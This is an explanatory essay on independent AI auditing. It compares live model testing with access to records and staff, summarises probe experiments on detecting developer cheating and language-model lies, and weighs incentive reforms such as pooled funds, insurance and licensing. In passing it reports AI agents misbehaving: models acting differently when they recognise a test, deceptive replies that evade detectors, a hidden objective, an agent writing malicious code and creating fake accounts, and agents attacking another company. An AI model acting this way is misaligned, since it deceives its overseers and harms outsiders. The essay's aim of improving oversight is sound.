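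Volkswagen's cars also behaved differently during a test they could recognise. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample models that do not think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that a random sample of past use does not help auditors anticipate new problems. Both points seem right, since auditors can sample real use to measure how often known failures happen and design tests to look for failures that have not happened yet.

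### Can more queries replace access?

Goyal and colleagues measured what auditors gain from access to a model's internal workings, more queries, and more computing power. They simulated three kinds of audit. In each, a small neural network called a probe did the auditor's job, and its size represented the auditor's computing power. They ran every combination of resources 64 times.

At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. At the next level, it also received the numerical score or word probabilities behind the answer. Higher levels added the model's hidden layers, the intermediate steps of its calculation, starting with the layer nearest the output.

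**Measuring a fairness gap.** The probe estimated how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups, much like the age gap in the hiring tool. The researchers trained 1,650 small models for this test and allowed 4 to 100 queries per estimate. With medium-sized and large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and more access reduced it by only 1 to 3. The small gain from access makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between outputs, which the auditor can already see.

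**Catching a dishonest developer.** Here the developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a different input. For example, the vendor of the hiring tool could receive an older applicant's CV and report a younger applicant's score. The researchers measured the chance that the probe would rate a random false answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

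With only the model's yes-or-no prediction, the probe stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. The raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05. More queries helped only when the probe had access to at least one of these, and made little difference beyond about 100 per model. In this task nothing could replace access, although auditors of a product already on sale could avoid the problem by using an ordinary customer account.

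**Detecting a language model's lies.** The researchers used transcripts from four openly available models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The table shows how well the probe distinguished lies from honest replies on average, using the same scale.

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as many transcripts almost made up for not seeing a hidden layer, and could fully make up for it in one of the four models, Mistral. Each additional layer added 0.01 or less on average, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

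But the probes had learned only from lies the model was instructed to tell. With full access and all the data, they scored 0.99 on those lies but 0.67 on others, such as falsely denying knowledge to a user who seemed dangerous. Training on more transcripts sometimes lowered the score on unfamiliar lies, perhaps because the probes became too specialised. An auditor with deep access and a detector that works well on familiar lies could still miss a new kind of deception.

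The first two experiments used tiny models and artificial data, so their numbers are not a guide to audits of commercial products. None of the three experiments varied the auditor's access to training data, model weights or company records. The differences between tasks are more useful than the numbers. A rule giving every auditor the same access would be unnecessarily intrusive for a simple fairness audit and could be too weak for an audit of a developer that might cheat.

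### What auditors can learn only from records and staff

Querying a model can sometimes prove that a particular text was in its training data, because the model repeats it, but a failure to repeat the text proves little. The company's data records and the people who assembled the data can show where it came from, what staff removed, and whether anyone had permission to use it. Training data can also help explain behaviour. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which one team of auditors had a model's weights and training data and found its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

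Testing a model's answers can't show how many employees are able to copy its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run it elsewhere. To judge the security of the weights, an auditor has to see who has access and read the logs of who used it. A simulated theft can test whether the protections work, but it can't show whether someone has already made a copy.

Tests of a released model also can't show how the company used it before release. Suppose staff let an unreleased model change the company's own software for four months, and nobody monitored it for the first two. The model may behave perfectly when an auditor tests it later. The auditor could learn about the two unmonitored months only from usage logs or the people involved.

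Live testing also cannot show what a company knew when it released a system. Suppose an engineer had warned managers in May that version 5 of the hiring tool would mark down older applicants, and a manager had released it anyway. A live test would find the eight-point gap with or without the warning. Messages and interviews would show that the company had known, which matters to a regulator choosing a penalty and to customers wondering whether the company will act on the next warning.

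Outsiders can learn little about a company's past incidents without its records. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving, and an AI classifier rated 121 of them as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and outsiders can't calculate a failure rate from them because only the companies know how often people used these agents. A company's logs could help verify the reports and estimate that rate. Records may also be the only evidence left once a company has deactivated a model, as in the Hugging Face investigation.

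An auditor with a million files needs someone who knows which ones matter. Interviews also let the auditor ask several people separately about the same decision and compare their answers. Chiodo goes further, arguing that auditors primarily need access to people and that a million documents are no more useful to them than none. That exaggerates the point, since METR learned a great deal from transcripts.

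### Costs, privacy and trade secrets

Document review is not always cheaper than live testing, as the token costs of METR's Hugging Face investigation showed. Chiodo says an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work.

Live tests of powerful agents can also put outsiders at risk. During safety testing, Anthropic's Claude Mythos wrote malicious code and created false accounts to urge a real developer to add the code to a project, Semafor reported. The agents were supposed to be attempting cyberattacks, but the people they targeted had not agreed to take part. Auditors who run such tests need to isolate the agents, which takes money and skill and makes the test less like real use.

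Companies worry most that deeper access will expose trade secrets. But Goyal and colleagues point out that even ordinary queries can help an outsider extract training data or train a competing model on the answers. So an auditor who sends 30,000 queries also poses some risk. If a company refuses to show a model's hidden layers, an auditor checking a fairness claim could accept more queries instead, but an auditor who suspects false answers should not.

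Live testing often protects privacy better than document review because an auditor can invent the test cases, such as made-up CVs that expose no real applicant. Samples of real conversations and training data can contain personal details, so companies have good reason to remove names or keep the files on their premises. But they can also use privacy as an excuse to withhold embarrassing material. An auditor can reduce this risk by reading the full records under a confidentiality agreement and redacting only the published report.

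### Which question needs which evidence

| Question | Evidence that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the tool treat two groups differently? | Live tests with many varied inputs; the outputs are usually enough |
| Do agents cheat or exceed their instructions? | Live tests, alone and in teams, plus transcripts of what the agents did |
| Is a serious failure rarer than 1 in 10,000? | About 30,000 clean runs on representative cases, or reliable records of real use |
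| Are the answers given to the auditor genuine? | Internal access, or queries through an ordinary customer account |
| Where did the training data come from? | Data records and interviews |
| Could someone steal the weights? | Access lists, logs and a simulated theft |
| Did a safeguard work all year? | Records from the whole year, plus a test that the safeguard can detect the problem |
| Did managers ignore a warning? | Messages, minutes and separate interviews |

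Records can also greatly reduce the number of runs a live test needs. Suppose a failure happens only with one unusual type of request, which makes up 1% of use, and happens once in every 100 requests of that type. Across all use, it happens once in 10,000 requests. An auditor who samples from all requests needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure, while one who finds this type of request in the incident log and tests only that type needs about 300.

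## What would lead auditors to test more?

Auditors would have more reason to test AI systems if clients couldn't dismiss them for reporting problems, if someone else paid for the tests, or if missed faults were more likely to cost them money. Each of the main proposals would change at least one of these conditions. Three of them (a common fund, assigned auditors and repeat measurements) have support from a field experiment on Gujarat's reform, which combined them. The others rest on weaker evidence or on comparisons with other industries.

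| Proposal | What changes for the auditor | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A common fund pays | The cost of testing and the client's hold over the fee | Gujarat's experiment, as part of a package |
| A regulator assigns auditors | The risk of losing the client | The same package |
| Insurers choose and pay | Whom the auditor has to satisfy | Analogy with fire and car insurance |
| Licences and an overseer | The chance that someone notices poor work, and the penalty for it | Non-randomised studies of PCAOB inspections |
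| Required minimum tests | Whether the auditor may skip a test | New York's bias audits |
| Repeat and unannounced tests | The chance that a false result comes to light | Gujarat's package for repeats; mixed results for surprise visits |
| Liability for careless reports | The cost of a missed fault | Court cases and analogy |

Only the New York evidence is about AI. In the earlier model of an auditor's decision, which uses invented figures, skipping a test costs the auditor $25,000 on average and running it costs $50,000.

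### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier companies pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so one that spent $40 billion would pay $20 million. Assessors would move to another company after a set period and could report interference through a protected channel.

If the fund chose the assessor and also reimbursed the test in the model, the assessor could run it at no cost. But an assessor who can bill for every test has no financial reason to stop testing, so someone at the fund would have to decide which tests are worth paying for.

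A fund with only a few contributors could still depend on them, since a company that disliked its assessors' findings could threaten to leave. Koivula and Tlaie also want the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, to provide the first money, and they acknowledge that pooling resources among competitors may raise antitrust concerns. In response, they propose that an independent non-profit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. That should keep companies out of individual appointments, but it doesn't stop them from leaving the fund. A compulsory fee like the one that finances the PCAOB would prevent that, but it needs a law. At least one likely contributor, Anthropic, supports pooled funding in its policy framework, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*.

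### Assignment by a regulator

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) calls for a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Companies could then no longer choose a lenient auditor.

Officials who assign auditors might choose them for political reasons. The federation warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, which is partly why it wants private auditors to do the technical work. A random draw from a list of qualified auditors would limit favouritism by both officials and companies.

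However, a random draw achieves little if the list is very short, and for some risks only two or three organisations may have the right skills. Developers also have legitimate reasons to object to particular auditors, such as poor security or a link with a competitor. The clearinghouse could hear such objections, but it would have to judge the reasons rather than give developers a set number of vetoes, because a company that could reject two auditors from a pool of three would in effect choose its own.

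The opt-in fee is a bigger weakness, because an AI company that expected a bad result could decline to join the scheme. Plants in the Gujarat experiment could not leave the reformed system.

### Insurers who pay for the losses

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes that the law require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would assess the developer's safety or hire specialists to do so. An insurer that accepted a lenient assessment would have to pay the resulting claims, while one that charged too much would lose the client. The insurer could require the developer to fix problems as a condition of cover, and a major change, such as a new frontier training run, would trigger a new assessment. The government would only have to set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay.

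Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the American product-testing company. It began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, backed by fire insurers. They needed honest assessments of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned down. Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests, an apparent conflict of interest, but Weil argues that the system still works because buyers are usually the people a product could hurt, so they want a safety mark they can trust.

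Many of the people AI could harm are not customers. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, it did not matter whether Hugging Face was an OpenAI customer. A developer's customers may lose nothing in such an incident, so they have little reason to demand stricter tests. Liability insurance could correct this, because the insurer would also pay for harm to people who are not customers. Weil compares it to car insurance. American car insurers pay when drivers injure pedestrians, and they fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

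The UL comparison is suggestive, but Weil offers no data on whether UL became more lenient after manufacturers started paying. It's also hard to separate customers from outsiders with electrical goods, since a faulty heater can burn down a neighbour's flat.

Insurance also does little about losses too large for any insurer to pay. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The average loss is $10 million a year, but an insurer with $10 billion can lose no more than that, so its average loss is only $100,000 a year. Its financial incentive to prevent the catastrophe therefore reflects only about 1% of the expected harm. Weil accepts this limit and wants public oversight of extreme risks, along with a rule that every frontier developer pay a share if one of them causes a catastrophe. US nuclear operators have a similar arrangement. Weil adds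 that better containment and monitoring would reduce both ordinary losses and catastrophes.

Sceptics also doubt that insurers can price AI risks without a record of past losses. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had such a record, and that they can charge more when a risk is unclear. But a developer can then pay the higher premium instead of having its system tested. It will want a $1 million test that would save it $3 million in premiums, but if the test would save only $500,000, it may prefer to pay the premium and leave the system's safety untested.

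AIUC-1 already links tests to insurance, but companies choose whether to buy either. Nobody has yet tried compulsory insurance for frontier AI.

### Licences and an overseer of auditors

A licence would show buyers which auditors meet a minimum standard, and an auditor that could lose it would have more reason to be careful. The non-profit Fathom promotes a scheme in which the government sets safety outcomes and licensed private organisations compete to verify them. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards.

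Some governments have started to move this way. According to Weil, Connecticut's new AI law creates a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verifiers. The EU's AI Office is developing a system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence, which it presented to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 (European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*). CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favour of standards for independent evaluators.

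Deciding who counts as independent will be hard. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published minimum conditions for its field. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that these conditions don't exclude evaluators who recently worked for the company they are evaluating or have a job offer from it, and that they let donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Stricter rules would make evaluators' conclusions easier to trust, but would also exclude many of the people who know how to test these models, because they were trained at AI companies.

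Qualified auditors are already scarce. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) noted that few outside organisations work in this field, and *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, found that the supply of capable evaluators lagged behind AI development. Licensing could raise fees by reducing the supply further. It would also favour large firms. If a licence cost $500,000 a year, a firm with 100 clients would need to add $5,000 to each fee to cover it, and a firm with 10 clients would need to add $50,000. Desai, whose own firm sells audits, warns that expensive assurance could also shut out smaller AI developers.

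Brundage and colleagues suggest tiered certificates and endorsements for particular specialities. A small team could then qualify to test for biological risks without showing that it can audit a whole company.

Weil's more basic objection is that a government able to second-guess the auditors' technical judgements would hardly need private auditors. This seems too strong, because an overseer can learn a lot by checking a small sample of audits, and the PCAOB's inspections seem to have improved audits that way. Still, neither a licence nor an overseer will produce more live tests if auditors can meet the standards by reviewing documents alone. Certifiers can already be accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 without running a client's AI.

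### The UK's 2025 roadmap

The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's technology department (DSIT), identifies four obstacles to a good assurance market. Buyers can't easily judge the quality of services, and assurance firms struggle to find people with the right mix of skills. Clients often withhold information, and there is too little joint research on new methods. The department also weighed three ways to improve quality.

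| Option | Main benefit | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Certify or register individual professionals | Firms could show that their staff are competent | Training and qualifications are still lacking |
| Certify audit methods, such as a bias test | Different firms would work more consistently | The process is slow and costly, and best practice is still changing |
| Accredit audit firms | Clients would have a recognised mark of quality | Few suitable standards exist |

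The UK government chose to start with assurance professionals, though it thought a regulated professional body would be premature. It also promised a consortium to develop the profession and an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

BCS, the professional body for IT, chairs the consortium, which had launched by June 2026. Its first-year tasks are to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills each role needs, and list the information auditors need from clients, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). A certification scheme may follow, probably for AI auditors first. Separately, UKAS, the national accreditation body, is developing accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers. The government that published the roadmap has since left office, so the later steps may change.

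The roadmap does more to improve auditors' skills than to change their incentives. A better-trained auditor on the same fixed fee would know which test to run but still lose money by running it. Its work on access to information could matter more, because clients would find it harder to call an ordinary request unreasonable.

### Required tests with published methods

A law or professional standard could require certain live tests. For hiring tools, it might require auditors to run the tool on 500 pairs of CVs that differ only in signs of age, and to publish how they made the pairs. No auditor could then win clients by leaving the test out, and outsiders could spot a badly designed test. American accountants required similar hands-on checks of inventory after the McKesson & Robbins fraud.

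Vendors may adjust their products to a test they can predict, as Volkswagen did. One remedy is to publish the method but keep the test cases secret. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has launched a programme to evaluate AI models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

Secret test cases won't help if auditors do only the required minimum. Nearly all of New York's auditors calculated only the ratios the law prescribes. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own measures and criteria. A standard could therefore combine a few fixed tests with a budget that auditors must spend on tests they choose.

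Large buyers could require tests without waiting for a new law. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments do this when they buy AI. Small businesses have less leverage. The European think tank interface notes that carmakers can demand certificates from their suppliers, but start-ups usually have to accept a big AI developer's terms or go without.

The choice of tests matters as much as their number. In September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology set out eight conditions for effective outside assessment. It warned that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cited New York's hiring law, which it considers too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. Someone also has to act on the results of the tests. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the conditions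 and once led responsible-AI work at Meta, argues that outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe (Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026)).

### Repeat measurements and unannounced tests

A regulator could order back-checks of AI audits too. Suppose an auditor invents 10 of the 100 results in a report, and a second auditor repeats a random 20% of the tests. The second auditor has about a 90% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of repeating at least one test whose result was invented. An auditor who expects a back-check has a strong reason to run the tests honestly.

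But a second auditor can't repeat a test that the first one didn't run, so back-checks would work best alongside required tests, like Gujarat's fixed list of pollutants.

Unannounced tests probably matter most when a company has something to hide, as PIP did. But if the auditor tests through an ordinary customer account, the company might mistake the unusual requests for misuse and suspend the account. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for good-faith testing if the testers follow established practice. That condition should reassure companies that attackers can't get the protection just by calling themselves auditors.

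### Liability for careless reports

If people harmed by an AI system could sue a negligent auditor, a missed fault would cost the auditor more. In the model, that cost starts at $5 million, and the test becomes worth running once it exceeds $10 million. The NTIA has suggested that independent evaluation may need both liability for auditors and legal protection for researchers.

The threat of a $10 million loss deters small evaluators less. One with $3 million in assets can lose at most $3 million, so skipping the test would cost it only $15,000 on average. Larger firms might refuse the work or narrow their conclusions. A draft federal bill would instead shield verifiers from civil liability for their conclusions, which could bring more of them into the market, according to the software vendor Airia.

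A narrower rule could avoid some of these problems. It would hold auditors liable only for negligence, let them defend themselves by showing that they had run recognised tests, and require them to carry insurance. Running these tests would be an auditor's best protection against a lawsuit. But the PIP litigation against TÜV Rheinland took more than a decade, and an auditor deciding whether to run another test may not worry about a judgment that far away.
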